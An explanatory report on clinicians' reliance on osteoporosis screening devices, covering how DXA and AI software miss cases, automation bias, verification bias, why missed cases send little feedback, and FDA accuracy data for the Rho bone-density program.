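# Clinicians' reliance on screening devices and the detection of false negatives, with osteoporosis as the main case

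## Osteoporosis, bone scans and what a false negative is

Osteoporosis is a disease in which bone loses mineral and internal structure until a fall from standing height can break it. Among Americans aged 65 or over who live in the community, 27.1% of women and 5.7% of men have it, according to the US Preventive Services Task Force's *Osteoporosis to Prevent Fractures* (2025). The Task Force is an independent panel that advises American clinicians on preventive care. Hip fractures do the most harm, and only 40% to 60% of people who break a hip regain their previous mobility.

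Osteoporosis usually causes no symptoms before the first fracture, so doctors look for it with devices, mainly dual-energy X-ray absorptiometry (DXA), a low-dose scan that measures the mineral in the hip and spine. Any such device will miss some cases. A false negative is a result that reports or implies no disease in a person who has it, and with osteoporosis neither the patient nor the doctor is likely to notice one. Clinicians also tend to follow a machine's output instead of searching and judging for themselves, which psychologists call automation bias. In bone screening the two problems compound each other, because a clinician who accepts a false negative may see nothing for years that casts doubt on it.

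### Why bone loss goes unnoticed

Adult bone renews itself throughout life. Cells called osteoclasts dissolve old bone, leaving small cavities, and cells called osteoblasts fill these with new tissue that then hardens with mineral. Bone density stays constant as long as osteoblasts replace as much bone as osteoclasts remove. Gomez-Mazinani, Ramirez-Villafaña and Gomez-Ramirez (2026), in *Radiographic Indices for Osteoporosis Screening Using CTI and CCR in Resource-Limited Settings*, report that density peaks in the third decade of life and that the most common cause of later loss is the fall in oestrogen after menopause. They explain that with less oestrogen, the body makes more RANKL, a signalling protein that causes osteoclasts to form, and less osteoprotegerin, a protein that blocks the signal. Osteoclasts become more numerous and live longer, while osteoblasts die sooner. Each round of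 renewal then removes slightly more bone than it replaces.

Bone loss is painless. The inner struts thin and the dense shell becomes porous, but the bone keeps its outward shape, the joints move as before, and ordinary walking puts far less load on the hip than would break it. A doctor examining the patient will usually find nothing either. Low body weight and a stooped back raise suspicion, but no single sign can rule the disease out. A weight under 51 kg is one of the stronger signs, yet roughly four in five women with osteoporosis weigh more than that. According to *Radiologic Bone Assessment in the Evaluation of Osteoporosis*, doctors could diagnose the disease only after a fragility fracture (a break from a minor fall) until the World Health Organization (WHO) redefined it by bone density in 1994.

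Even fractures can go unnoticed. A collapsed vertebra may cause back pain, a stoop or a loss of height, but doctors identify only a minority of vertebral fractures, according to *Reporting dual energy X-ray absorptiometry scans in adult fracture risk assessment* (Peel and Griffin, 2019), the British standards for bone scan reports.

A broken hip causes pain, swelling, bruising, deformity and loss of movement. If a radiologist overlooks the crack on the first X-ray and reports no fracture, the patient still cannot stand on the leg, so the doctor sees that the report does not fit the patient, and someone orders another scan. A woman with a falsely normal bone density result, by contrast, goes home feeling exactly as she would if the result were correct.

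Older people have many ordinary X-rays, but these are not a reliable second check for osteoporosis. Thin bone looks more transparent on film, but so does healthy bone when the exposure is too strong. GPnotebook's *Plain radiography in the diagnosis of osteoporosis*, a reference page for clinicians, advises against using ordinary X-rays either to diagnose or to exclude the disease, and states that bone loss becomes visible only at about 30%. Simmons (2009), in *Chest x-ray clues to osteoporosis*, a Yale medical thesis, cites a range of 25% to 40%, along with a study of spine films in which all nine readers could reliably recognise low density only after a loss of 60% or more. Osteoporosis is defined as bone density at least 2.5 standard deviations below the young adult average. Simmons equates one standard deviation with a loss of 10% to 15%, so a patient at that threshold has lost roughly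 25% to 38%. On these figures, bone loss becomes visible on an X-ray at about the point where osteoporosis begins, and often well after it.

*Revisiting the radiographic assessment of osteoporosis*, a systematic review, looked for evidence behind the claim that small children must lose 20% to 40% of their bone before the loss shows on an X-ray. None of the 5,592 publications it found established that figure. This does not refute the adult estimates, but it suggests treating them as rough.

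Simmons's own experiment supports the same conclusion without relying on any percentage. Two chest radiologists read side-view chest films from 100 patients without knowing their DXA results. On DXA, about a third of the patients were normal, a third had moderately low bone density and a third had osteoporosis. The radiologists were good at recognising signs of late disease, such as wedge-shaped vertebrae, but poor at recognising early disease.

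### From questionnaire to treatment

Screening often starts with questions. FRAX, the most studied risk calculator, uses a person's age, sex, height and weight, plus yes-or-no answers about earlier fractures, a parent's broken hip, smoking, steroid tablets, rheumatoid arthritis, other causes of bone loss and heavy drinking. It estimates the ten-year probability of a hip fracture and of a "major osteoporotic fracture", meaning a fracture of the hip, spine, wrist or shoulder. For a 65-year-old white woman of average build with no risk factors, the US Preventive Services Task Force gives probabilities of 1.3% for a hip fracture and 9.3% for any major fracture. Because the answers are only yes or no, a patient on a high dose of steroids scores the same as one on a low dose. FRAX also does not take falls into account.

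If the risk looks high enough, or if the patient belongs to a group that guidelines say to scan anyway, the next step is DXA. The scanner passes X-rays of two energies through the hip and lower spine. Bone and soft tissue absorb the two energies in different proportions, which allows the software to separate the mineral from the flesh around it. Dividing the mineral in grams by the scanned area in square centimetres gives bone mineral density (BMD). The software then compares the patient with healthy young adults:

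T-score = (patient's BMD − average BMD of young adults) ÷ standard deviation of young adults' BMD

Under the WHO definitions, a T-score of −1 or higher is normal, a score between −1 and −2.5 is osteopenia (low bone mass), and a score of −2.5 or lower is osteoporosis. The lowest valid score among the reported sites determines the diagnosis. If the reference average is 0.90 g/cm² and the standard deviation is 0.12 (figures chosen for easy arithmetic), a woman with a BMD of 0.60 has a T-score of (0.60 − 0.90) ÷ 0.12 = −2.5, which is osteoporosis. A woman with a BMD of 0.61 has a T-score of about −2.4, which is osteopenia, though her bones are hardly any stronger. Peel and Griffin cite a long-term precision error for DXA of 1.6%, or about 0.01 g/cm² at this density, so two scans of the same woman could give different diagnoses.

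A specialist then writes the report. Under the British standards, it should be a single sheet with a table of densities and T-scores, the diagnostic category in one word ("normal", "osteopenia" or "osteoporosis"), a comment on how reliable the measurements are, the patient's risk factors, an estimate of fracture risk and advice on what to do. The one-word category is included because family doctors enter it as a code in the patient's record. Peel and Griffin note that the recipient usually has neither the images nor the expertise to judge whether a result is valid. They therefore make the specialist responsible for leaving out unreliable measurements, and warn that a falsely high density risks "false reassurance".

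A family doctor usually decides on treatment. American doctors commonly offer drugs to patients with a T-score of −2.5 or lower, and to patients with osteopenia whose FRAX estimate reaches 20% for a major fracture or 3% for a hip fracture. Bisphosphonates, a widely used class of drug, slow the osteoclasts. In the placebo-controlled trials that the US Preventive Services Task Force pooled, bisphosphonates cut vertebral fractures by about half and hip fractures by about a third, although the confidence interval for hip fractures (0.45 to 1.00) only just excludes a harmful effect. A patient with a false negative scan loses the chance of that benefit, as does a patient whose questionnaire answers put her below the threshold for a scan that would have found the disease.

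### Who should have a scan, and what screening achieves

In January 2025 the US Preventive Services Task Force recommended osteoporosis screening for all women aged 65 or over, and for younger women past menopause who are at increased risk. For the younger group, it suggests looking first for risk factors such as low weight or smoking, then using a risk calculator, and only then deciding whether to do a DXA scan. It found insufficient evidence to recommend for or against screening men. The advice covers adults aged 40 or over who have no known osteoporosis or earlier fragility fracture, are not on long-term steroids, and have no other illness that causes bone loss.

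Three randomised trials support the recommendation, with 42,009 older European women in the pooled analysis. Two of them, SCOOP and ROSE, used FRAX first and invited only the high-risk women for DXA. The third, SOS, combined bone density with other tests. The systematic review behind the recommendation, *Screening for Osteoporosis to Prevent Fractures* (2025), found 17% fewer hip fractures with screening than with usual care (relative risk 0.83, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.93) and 6% fewer major fractures (0.94, 0.88 to 0.99). This is about five fewer hip fractures and six fewer major fractures per 1,000 women over roughly four to five years.

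The effect is small, and the trials establish it only for women like those who took part. None tested DXA alone, and none included men or younger women, so the recommendation for women under 65 rests on indirect evidence. The trials also compared whole programmes with usual care, so their results do not show how many of the fractures in the screened groups occurred in women whose disease the screening had missed.

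Most fragility fractures happen to people whose T-score is above −2.5, partly because far more people have scores in that range. Density on its own predicts hip fractures only moderately well, with values between 0.64 and 0.86 across 12 cohorts on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If a woman with a correctly measured T-score of −1.8 later breaks her wrist, the scan did not predict the fracture, but it was not a false negative for osteoporosis as the T-score defines it. A woman whose true score is −2.7 but whose report reads "osteopenia" has had a false negative, whether or not she ever breaks a bone. A woman with a normal T-score and an unrecognised osteoporotic fracture of the spine has also had a false negative, because doctors may diagnose osteoporosis from such a fracture whatever the density.

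### What the clinician can check without the device

Any clinician can gather much of the information relevant to fracture risk in a few minutes with the patient and a medical record. The record gives the patient's age, which the Task Force regards as a stronger determinant of fragility fractures than bone density. Earlier fractures and steroid prescriptions are in the notes, or the patient can report them. The clinician can estimate height loss by measuring the patient and asking how tall she used to be. A loss of 4 cm or more makes a vertebral fracture likely.

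A clinician can redo the T-score arithmetic but has no independent way to check the bone mineral density (BMD) used in it. She can, however, notice when a result doesn't fit what she knows about the patient. If a 78-year-old on long-term steroids has lost 5 cm in height but has a normal spine result, her doctor has good reason to request images of the spine and ask whether a collapsed vertebra or arthritis has raised the reading. DXA errors of this kind are well known. A 66-year-old with no fractures, steroid use or height loss might have an equally wrong result, but nothing in her history would suggest the error.

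How easily a clinician can make such a check also depends on how the reassuring result is reported. A measured number makes it easiest. A clinician who sees a spine T-score of −0.8 beside a hip T-score of −2.3 may question the spine score, and can also see how close the patient is to a cut-off. A clinician who reads only a printed "normal" sees neither. The least informative output is no message at all, which arises in opportunistic screening, the search for disease on images that doctors ordered for another reason. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Deep Learning for the Prediction of Osteoporosis* presents opportunistic screening of ordinary X-rays by software as a way around the low rate of DXA scanning. If such software alerts the clinician only when it finds low density, the clinician cannot tell from the screen whether a patient is healthy, was missed, or had an image that the software never analysed.

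### Measures of accuracy

To count misses, researchers compare a device's results with those of a better test, called the reference test. For software that reads X-rays, the reference is usually DXA. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the device flags, and specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it does not flag. Both measures start from whether a person has the disease, which a clinician looking at a result does not yet know, so the clinician needs two other measures. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the disease, and the false omission rate is the share of unflagged people who have it.

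These last two depend heavily on how common the disease is. The table applies a hypothetical device with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity to 1,000 American women and 1,000 American men aged 65 or over, using the prevalence figures given at the start.

| Per 1,000 people aged 65 or over | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Have osteoporosis | 271 | 57 |
| Have it, and the device flags them | 217 | 46 |
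| Have it, and the device misses them | 54 | 11 |
| Do not have it, but the device flags them | 146 | 189 |
| Do not have it, and the device leaves them unflagged | 583 | 754 |
| Positive predictive value | 60% | 20% |
| False omission rate | 8.5% | 1.4% |

The device misses one in five people with osteoporosis among both women and men. An unflagged woman has about a one in 12 chance of having osteoporosis, and an unflagged man about one in 70. A device can therefore have a low false omission rate and still miss a large share of the people it is meant to find.

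### Automation bias

The idea of automation bias comes from aviation. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots fly scenarios in computerised cockpits, and described the bias as using automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". In *Automation*, Skitka reports a related experiment in which 80 students did a simplified flight task. Students with an automated monitor missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, while those without one missed an average of 0.18 of the same six.

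One of the two kinds of error that automation bias causes is the omission error, in which a clinician misses something because the software did not flag it. Suppose a 70-year-old woman has an abdominal CT scan for kidney stones, and software checks the same images for weak bone but raises no alert. The radiologist, who would otherwise have looked along the spine, moves on and overlooks a plainly visible collapsed vertebra. This is automation bias because the radiologist could have found the collapse without the software. A family doctor who accepts a wrong "normal" for a patient with no risk factors also misses the disease, but no amount of vigilance would have revealed it.

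A commission error is acting on something the machine wrongly flagged. DXA scanners can measure the heights of the vertebrae semi-automatically, but Peel and Griffin warn that this method cannot tell a fracture from a deformity with another cause. For example, the software might mark a wedge-shaped vertebra, and a doctor might then record a fracture and prescribe a bisphosphonate without an expert checking the image. If the patient was born with a vertebra of that shape, the doctor has made a commission error.

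## Theory: why a missed case sends no signal back

When screening software wrongly flags a patient, a more accurate test usually exposes the error within weeks. When the software misses a patient, nobody orders that test. Clinicians therefore learn about a device almost entirely from the patients it flags, whose results give little information about the patients it misses.

### A fall in sensitivity, seen from the clinic

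Suppose 10,000 older women have had X-rays for various reasons, and software reads the images and flags women who should have a DXA scan. Of the 10,000 women, 2,000 have osteoporosis. This share is realistic, since *Epidemiological transition to mortality and refracture following an initial fracture* reports that 22% of the 2,046 women aged 60 or over in an Australian cohort had osteoporosis at the hip. Assume for now that DXA is always right. The software has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%.

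The software's sensitivity could fall to 60% while everything else stays the same, for example because the hospital bought new X-ray machines whose images the software handles badly.

| Per 10,000 women, 2,000 with osteoporosis | Sensitivity 80% | Sensitivity 60% |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 1,600 | 1,200 |
| False negatives | 400 | 800 |
| False positives | 800 | 800 |
| True negatives | 7,200 | 7,200 |
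| Positive predictive value | 67% | 60% |
| False omission rate | 5.3% | 10% |

The software now misses 800 women, up from 400. The positive predictive value, the only one of these measures that a clinic sees in its ordinary work, has fallen by seven percentage points. It falls so little because true positives drop by a quarter and flagged women by a sixth, which lowers the ratio between them by only a tenth. The change would be even harder to notice with a more specific device. If the specificity were 99%, there would be just 80 false positives, and the positive predictive value would fall from 95% to 94% while the number of missed women doubled.

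A drop from 67% to 60% is also hard to distinguish from chance. Detecting it by the usual statistical standards (a 5% significance level and 80% power) takes about 800 DXA results from flagged women before the change and 800 after. In the example, that means screening roughly 3,400 women before and 4,100 after. A doctor with 100 screened patients would see DXA confirm osteoporosis in 16 of 24 flagged women before the change and in 12 of 20 after, and would have no reason to think anything had changed.

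The false omission rate is more informative because it nearly doubles, but measuring it requires scanning women whom the software did not flag. Even a doctor who knew the true diagnosis of every unflagged patient might not be alarmed, because her reassurance would have been correct for about 95 in 100 of them before the change and 90 in 100 after it.

Something similar happened with the Epic Sepsis Model, software that hundreds of American hospitals used to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Sánchez (2026) reports in *Augmentation or erosion?* that hospitals adopted it before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, it had missed two-thirds of sepsis episodes. Sánchez's explanation is that clinicians see alerts one patient at a time and cannot judge performance across a population. Sepsis makes people visibly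 ill within hours or days, so those clinicians had a far better chance of noticing missed cases than doctors screening for osteoporosis.

### Verification bias

If only flagged women have DXA, a hospital cannot measure the software's sensitivity from its own records. Sensitivity is the share of women with osteoporosis whom the software flags, but the hospital can count only the women whose osteoporosis DXA has confirmed. In the example, the records show 1,600 women with osteoporosis, all of them flagged, so the calculated sensitivity is 1,600 ÷ 1,600, or 100%. After the fall in sensitivity, the calculation is 1,200 ÷ 1,200, which is still 100%. The result would be the same if the software found only one of the 2,000 cases. Specificity calculated from these records would be zero, because every healthy woman who had a DXA scan had it after a false alarm.

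Statisticians call this verification bias. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* explains that it usually arises because many reference tests are too invasive or expensive to perform on everyone. DXA is painless and uses little radiation, but a hospital that could scan all 10,000 women would not need the software.

In practice, a few people with negative results do get the reference test, and statisticians can try to correct for those who don't. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives an invented example of cancer screening by imaging. Of 500 patients, 100 have abnormal images, and 75 of these have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 patients with normal images, 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5. Counting only patients who had a biopsy gives a sensitivity of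 50 ÷ 55, or 91%. But only one in ten patients with normal images had a biopsy, so the 5 cancers found suggest about 50 in the whole group. Scaling up the group with abnormal images in the same way gives about 67 cancers, so the corrected sensitivity is 67 ÷ 117, or 57%.

The correction depends heavily on a few patients. If the 40 biopsies had found two cancers instead of five, the corrected sensitivity would be 77%. If they had found none, it would be 100%, because scaling up zero still gives zero. Cronin and Vickers found this problem in a published cervical screening study of self-collected swabs tested for human papillomavirus. Of the 435 participants, 122 had the reference examination. The study reported a corrected sensitivity of 100% because no false negatives were found among the women examined. Cronin and Vickers calculated that a single false negative would have cut the figure to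 70%.

The standard correction also assumes that only the screening result influenced who got the reference test, which is doubtful for osteoporosis. A doctor who orders DXA for an unflagged woman usually has a reason, such as a steroid prescription or height loss, so the unflagged women who get tested are more likely to have the disease than those who do not. Scaling up from the tested women would overstate the number of missed cases. Testing a random sample of unflagged women would avoid this, but ordinary care does not produce such a sample.

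### What the number of flagged women can reveal

A hospital can easily count how many women the software flags. In the example the share falls from 24% to 20% when sensitivity falls, and an attentive manager might take that as a warning. The difficulty is that three quantities determine the share:

Share flagged = sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)

Prevalence here means the share of screened women who have osteoporosis. If it changes, the share the software flags changes too, even though it works as before. The table holds specificity at 90% and varies sensitivity and prevalence.

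| Sensitivity | Prevalence | Women flagged per 10,000 | Positive predictive value | Women missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 2,400 | 67% | 400 |
| 60% | 20% | 2,000 | 60% | 800 |
| 80% | 14.3% | 2,000 | 57% | 286 |
| 60% | 28% | 2,400 | 70% | 1,120 |

A manager who sees 2,000 flagged women instead of 2,400 cannot tell whether the software has begun to miss 800 women with osteoporosis, or whether it still works properly but fewer women have the disease, so that it now misses 286. The positive predictive value hardly helps, since it is 60% when the software is failing and 57% when it is working properly.

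A steady number of flagged women does not prove that the software is safe either. Suppose the hospital opens a clinic for older patients who fall, and prevalence among the screened women rises to 28% while the software's sensitivity drops to 60%. The software still flags 2,400 women, and DXA confirms a slightly larger share of them than before. Neither measure shows a problem, but the number of missed women has almost tripled.

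Prevalence does differ this much between groups of older women. The American figure for women aged 65 or over is 27%, but only 17% of the 8,065 women of that age in *Hip fracture in women without osteoporosis* (2005) had a T-score of −2.5 or lower at the hip. *Deterioration of Cortical and Trabecular Microstructure Identifies Women With Osteopenia* (Chapurlat, Bui and colleagues, 2019) reports a share of about 7% in two French cohorts with an average age of 67. Some of the gap comes from differences in age, recruitment and the part of the skeleton measured, but a hospital's mix of patients can change in similar ways.

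The manager could recover sensitivity from these counts if she knew that specificity was still 90%. With a positive predictive value of 60%, the 2,000 flagged women include 800 false positives. At 90% specificity, 800 false positives imply 8,000 women without osteoporosis and therefore 2,000 with it, of whom the software found 1,200, or 60%. But she has not measured specificity in her own hospital, and new X-ray machines that lowered sensitivity could easily have changed specificity as well.

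### A later fracture as feedback

Some of the missed women will eventually break a bone, but for several reasons a fracture is much poorer evidence of a missed case than a cancer found after a clear mammogram. In breast screening, a woman whose cancer was missed may later find a lump. If a biopsy then shows cancer, the screening service can go back to the earlier images.

Fractures come late, if at all. Among the 114 women with osteoporosis whom Chapurlat and colleagues followed in France, 15% had a fracture within two years and 23% within four. One of the two cohorts was followed for eight years, and 24 of its 38 women with osteoporosis had no fracture in that time. Over eight years, a hospital may replace its software, and the doctor who accepted the original result may move or retire.

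The clinician who treats the fracture is often not the one who relied on the screening result. *An 11-year longitudinal analysis of refracture rates and public hospital service utilisation* counted 388,743 first recorded fractures among people aged 50 or over in New South Wales, Australia. Public hospitals managed 94% of them, typically through the emergency department, and in 41% of cases the patient received emergency treatment without admission. An emergency doctor setting a wrist has little reason to look up how software had classified an X-ray six years earlier. The family doctor may receive a discharge letter, but it will probably describe a fall and a broken wrist, which need no further explanation.

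A DXA scan after the fracture does not show whether a woman already had osteoporosis when the software screened her, because women continue to lose bone as they age. If her T-score is −2.8 today, she may have had osteoporosis when the software did not flag her, or she may have developed it since.

The biggest problem is that most fragility fractures happen to people with T-scores above −2.5. In the French cohort with eight years of follow-up, 92 of the 106 women who had a fracture started with a T-score above −2.5. *Hip fracture in women without osteoporosis* reports that 54% of the 243 American women who broke a hip during up to five years of follow-up did not have osteoporosis at the start. *Evaluating the Performance of the WHO International Reference Standard for Osteoporosis Diagnosis* cites two more cohorts. In an American study, 82% of the 2,259 women who reported fractures had T-scores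 above −2.5, as did 56% of women and 79% of men with fractures outside the spine in a Rotterdam study.

These percentages vary with the type of fracture and how researchers measured density. The French and American hip measurements probably overstate the share of fractures in women without osteoporosis, since some of these women would have had osteoporosis at the spine. Still, the pattern is consistent, and an Australian analysis reached a similar conclusion with a different method. It estimated that low bone density accounts for 16% of fractures in women and 15% in men, after allowing for people with low density who would have broken a bone anyway, according to Healio's *Two-thirds of all fractures not attributable to osteoporosis* (2019).

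The difference in risk between osteopenia and osteoporosis can be modest. *Variation in Osteoporosis Treatment Gaps Across Fracture-Related and Elective Orthopedic Surgeries* looked at Taiwanese surgical patients who had a bone scan before their operation and no recorded osteoporosis treatment in the year after it. There were 4.3 major fractures per 1,000 person-years among patients with normal density, 16.1 among those with osteopenia and 21.7 among those with osteoporosis. The confidence intervals for osteopenia and osteoporosis overlap.

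In the French study, about 37% of the women with osteoporosis had a fracture within eight years, against 18% of the others. If the same rates applied in the invented example, then with a sensitivity of 80%, 147 women with missed osteoporosis and 1,267 women without osteoporosis would break a bone, which is 18.6% of the 7,600 unflagged women. With a sensitivity of 60%, the number of missed women who break a bone would double to 295, but the fracture rate among unflagged women would rise only to 19.5%, so a doctor with 100 unflagged patients would see about one more fracture in eight years.

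A single fracture is also weak evidence that the software missed a case. An unflagged woman starts with a 5.3% chance of being a missed case. If she breaks a bone within eight years, the chance rises to about 10%, so a doctor who assumed the software was right would still be correct about nine times out of ten. If she goes eight years without a fracture, the chance falls to about 4%.

This calculation rests on only 38 women with osteoporosis, and the women whom screening misses may differ from them. Missed women might have fewer fractures because their bone loss is milder, or more because nobody treats them. But the conclusion does not depend much on the exact fracture rate. Even if missed women had fractures at twice the French rate, the share of unflagged women with a fracture would rise only from 20.5% to 23.2% as sensitivity fell.

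Researchers sometimes follow up people who test negative instead of giving them the reference test, and count them as healthy if nothing happens. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a study of scans for blood clots in the lung, in which 131 patients had normal or nearly normal results. Only 57 of them had the reference test. The researchers counted the other 74 as free of clots because no sign of one appeared during follow-up. This is a reasonable compromise, since an untreated clot in the lung is likely to cause trouble fairly soon. It would work poorly for osteoporosis, because 253 of the 400 missed women would go eight years without a fracture and researchers would count them as healthy.

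### AI omission trust

Even a perfectly rational clinician would learn little from the feedback described above. Karraz and Shahin (2026), in *MDEF-AI*, argue that clinicians also draw the wrong conclusion when software raises no alert. They call this "AI omission trust" and define it as treating a missing alert or a low-risk result as positive evidence that the patient is safe, regardless of how often the software misses cases. Their paper is conceptual and contains no data, and they present the idea as a hypothesis for others to test.

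Karraz and Shahin combine three older ideas. Signal detection theory, the mathematical study of how observers tell signals from noise, implies that the more a person trusts a detector, the more she will infer from its failure to go off. Research on cognitive closure suggests that people under time pressure welcome a reason to stop searching. Research on blame shows that people judge harmful omissions less severely than harmful acts. From these ideas they conclude that when software misses a disease and the clinician then misses it too, the incident record will show only the clinician's mistake.

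This behaviour is partly sensible. In the invented example, a woman has a 20% chance of osteoporosis before the software reads her X-ray and a 5.3% chance if it does not flag her, so the missing flag is evidence that she does not have the disease. A clinician goes wrong if she overestimates the strength of that evidence, for instance by still relying on the 5.3% figure after the software's sensitivity has fallen and the true chance has risen to 10%. She also goes wrong if she stops checking for other evidence, such as the patient's height or the shape of her vertebrae. To confirm the hypothesis, researchers would therefore have to show that a negative result reassures clinicians more than the error rate justifies, or that clinicians check less than they would without the software.

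Karraz and Shahin say that omission trust differs from automation bias because automation bias concerns recommendations that software actually makes. This is hard to reconcile with the history of the term. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on automated advice in hiring, quotes the definition by Mosier and colleagues, which explicitly includes omission errors. Skitka also reported a flight experiment that measured these errors.

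Medical researchers have used the term in the same way. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports that participants missed 28.7% more prescribing errors when the software failed to give an alert than when they worked without software, and counts these omissions as automation bias. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, the bias is reportedly strongest when a machine advises that a case is normal. Researchers had therefore already measured this behaviour when Karraz and Shahin wrote that nobody had directly investigated omission trust. Their statement is true only of the new label and perhaps of the precise belief it describes.

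The term "omission trust" may still be useful. A clinician can miss a collapsed vertebra because she took the lack of an alert as proof of health, or because she was busy and looked only where the software directed her. Both are omission errors, but they need different remedies. Telling clinicians the software's miss rate might correct the mistaken belief but would do little for a clinician who was too busy to look. Karraz and Shahin emphasize belief, which makes omission trust one possible cause of omission errors rather than a separate kind of failure.

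One way to reduce overreliance is cognitive forcing, in which a clinician must commit to her own judgement before she sees the software's result. Karraz and Shahin's other main claim is that this cannot work against omission trust, because without an alert there is no decision at which to intervene. In their example, a radiology department uses software that finds 95% of lung nodules. When the software flags an X-ray, the radiologist must record her own assessment before viewing the software's finding, but nothing prompts her to do so when the software reports no findings.

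But the department in this illustration has chosen to apply its rule only to flagged patients, which undermines the rule. If the radiologist has to record an independent view only when the software has found something, she can tell from the request that it has. To keep her judgement independent, the department would have to ask for it on every X-ray, flagged or not, and she would have to read each image before learning whether there was an alert. Karraz and Shahin themselves recommend that software in high-risk settings prompt clinicians to check negative results, so they too accept that intervention is possible at this point.

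In the invented bone example, suppose that a radiologist who reads the X-rays before seeing the software's results would notice a collapsed vertebra or some other sign of osteoporosis in a quarter of the women the software misses. She would find 100 of the 400 missed cases, or 200 of the 800 after the software's sensitivity falls. If she looked closely only at flagged images, she would find none of them. Her own reading is twice as useful after the software deteriorates, but she would normally see no sign that it had.

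Reading every case first requires 10,000 readings, which takes up much of the time that the software might have saved. A radiologist may change her recorded opinion once she sees that there is no alert, and how often clinicians do so is a question for experiments. A family doctor who receives a printed "normal" has no image to read, but she could still write down her estimate of the patient's risk before opening the report. Karraz and Shahin's claim does hold where a hospital lets software remove apparently normal images from the queue, because no clinician then opens those cases.

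Hospitals can record what the software did in a missed case, although Karraz and Shahin write that the harm leaves no trace of the software because it produced no output to log. Several of their own examples involve an output that a hospital can store, including a "no findings" report, a low-risk sepsis score and a skin lesion classified as benign. A hospital can also record that software analysed an image at a certain time and raised no alert. Karraz and Shahin themselves recommend that incident forms ask whether an AI system was active and what result it gave, which would be pointless if the information could not exist. The gap they describe is real wherever hospitals do not keep such records, but better record-keeping can close it. Osteoporosis presents a more basic obstacle, since nobody files an incident report about a miss that nobody has recognised.

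Growing trust in the software could also remove one of the few ways hospitals discover misses by accident. Suppose doctors at first send 200 unflagged women for DXA because something seems wrong, and 20 of them have osteoporosis. As the doctors come to trust the software, they send only 20 such women, of whom two have the disease. The hospital now knows of two misses instead of 20, so its staff may reasonably believe that the software has improved, even though it still misses 400 women.

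## Accuracy studies of bone density software: what no alert means

A hospital that sends only flagged patients for DXA cannot count the patients its software misses. Before the software goes on sale, a developer can measure how many it misses by running it on stored X-rays from people who have already had DXA. Everyone in such a test has a DXA result, whether or not the software flags them, so verification bias does not distort the figures.

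Rho, a program from the Canadian company 16 Bit, looks for low bone density on X-rays taken for other reasons. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it in April 2024 as the first device of its kind, and the public record of its accuracy testing is one of the fullest for such software. The FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for Rho* reports that the program missed more than half of the people with low density in each of the two American test sets. When Rho does not flag a patient, neither the radiologist nor the referring doctor receives any output.

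### How software estimates bone density

An ordinary X-ray machine makes a single exposure and cannot separate mineral from soft tissue as DXA does. The brightness of a bone therefore also depends on the machine's settings and the amount of soft tissue around it, so software cannot measure density directly from the image. Developers instead train a neural network, a program that adjusts itself to fit examples, on thousands of X-rays from people whose DXA results they know. The network picks up patterns in the image that tend to accompany high or low density.

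*Opportunistic assessment of osteoporosis using hip and pelvic X-rays with OsteoSight™* (Pignolo, Connell and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps in one such program, from the British company Naitive. OsteoSight first rejects images that show the wrong body part or contain metal, such as an artificial hip. It then outlines the top of the thigh bone, and rejects the image if the bone runs out of the frame or lies at the wrong angle. Next it standardises the brightness, and a neural network estimates the density of the femoral neck, the narrow part of the thigh bone just below the hip joint. If the estimate falls below a fixed threshold, the doctor reading the X-ray gets a report.

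Rho accepts X-rays of the chest, spine, pelvis, knee or hand, so it often estimates the density of bones that are not in the picture. This can work because bone loss tends to affect the whole skeleton, though not evenly. *Opportunistic Screening of Low Bone Mineral Density From Standard X-Rays* (Bilbily, Syme and colleagues, 2024) reports that 16 Bit trained the program on 62,023 pairs of X-rays and DXA scans from 13 clinics in Ontario, with the two images in each pair taken less than a year apart.

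Rho uses the patient's age and sex as well as the image, so some of its accuracy may come from them. Bilbily and colleagues, several of whom work for 16 Bit, compared Rho with age alone. In their American test set, a randomly chosen woman with low bone density was older than a randomly chosen woman without it 71% of the time, while Rho gave the woman with low density the higher score 82% of the time. Statisticians call this probability the area under the curve (AUC) and write it as a decimal, here 0.71 for age and 0.82 for Rho.

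### Three tests of Rho

The FDA file covers three sets of patients aged 50 or over. It defines low BMD as a T-score below −1 at the femoral neck or the lower spine, a range that includes both osteopenia and osteoporosis. A patient Rho misses may therefore have only mild bone loss.

| | Toronto clinics | OneMedNet (US) | Osteoarthritis Initiative (US) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 3,729 | 513 | 591 |
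| Women with low BMD | 89% | 69% | 51% |
| Men with low BMD | 66% | 52% | 28% |
| Sensitivity | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| Specificity | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| AUC | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.82 |

The Toronto clinics belong to the same company as the 13 clinics that supplied the training images. Compared with Toronto, sensitivity was a third lower in the records OneMedNet provided from six American sites, and nearly half lower among participants with painful knee arthritis from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, an American study.

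Rho's sensitivity for low BMD was even lower in some groups. In the Osteoarthritis Initiative, it was 22% for men, 24% for patients with hand or wrist X-rays, and 28% for those with knee X-rays. In the OneMedNet set, it was 29% for patients with knee X-rays. The FDA names these four subgroups as having a sensitivity below 30%, but its results contain other reasonably large subgroups below 30%, including people in their fifties in the Osteoarthritis Initiative (26%) and people with a body mass index above 30 in the OneMedNet set (29%).

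Before the study, 16 Bit set a goal that the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity would exceed 0.5 in the Toronto and OneMedNet sets. Rho missed this goal in the OneMedNet set, where the interval ran from 0.41 to 0.50, but met its goals for specificity and AUC. The FDA concluded that the low sensitivity suggested only a "small probable benefit", but still approved the device.

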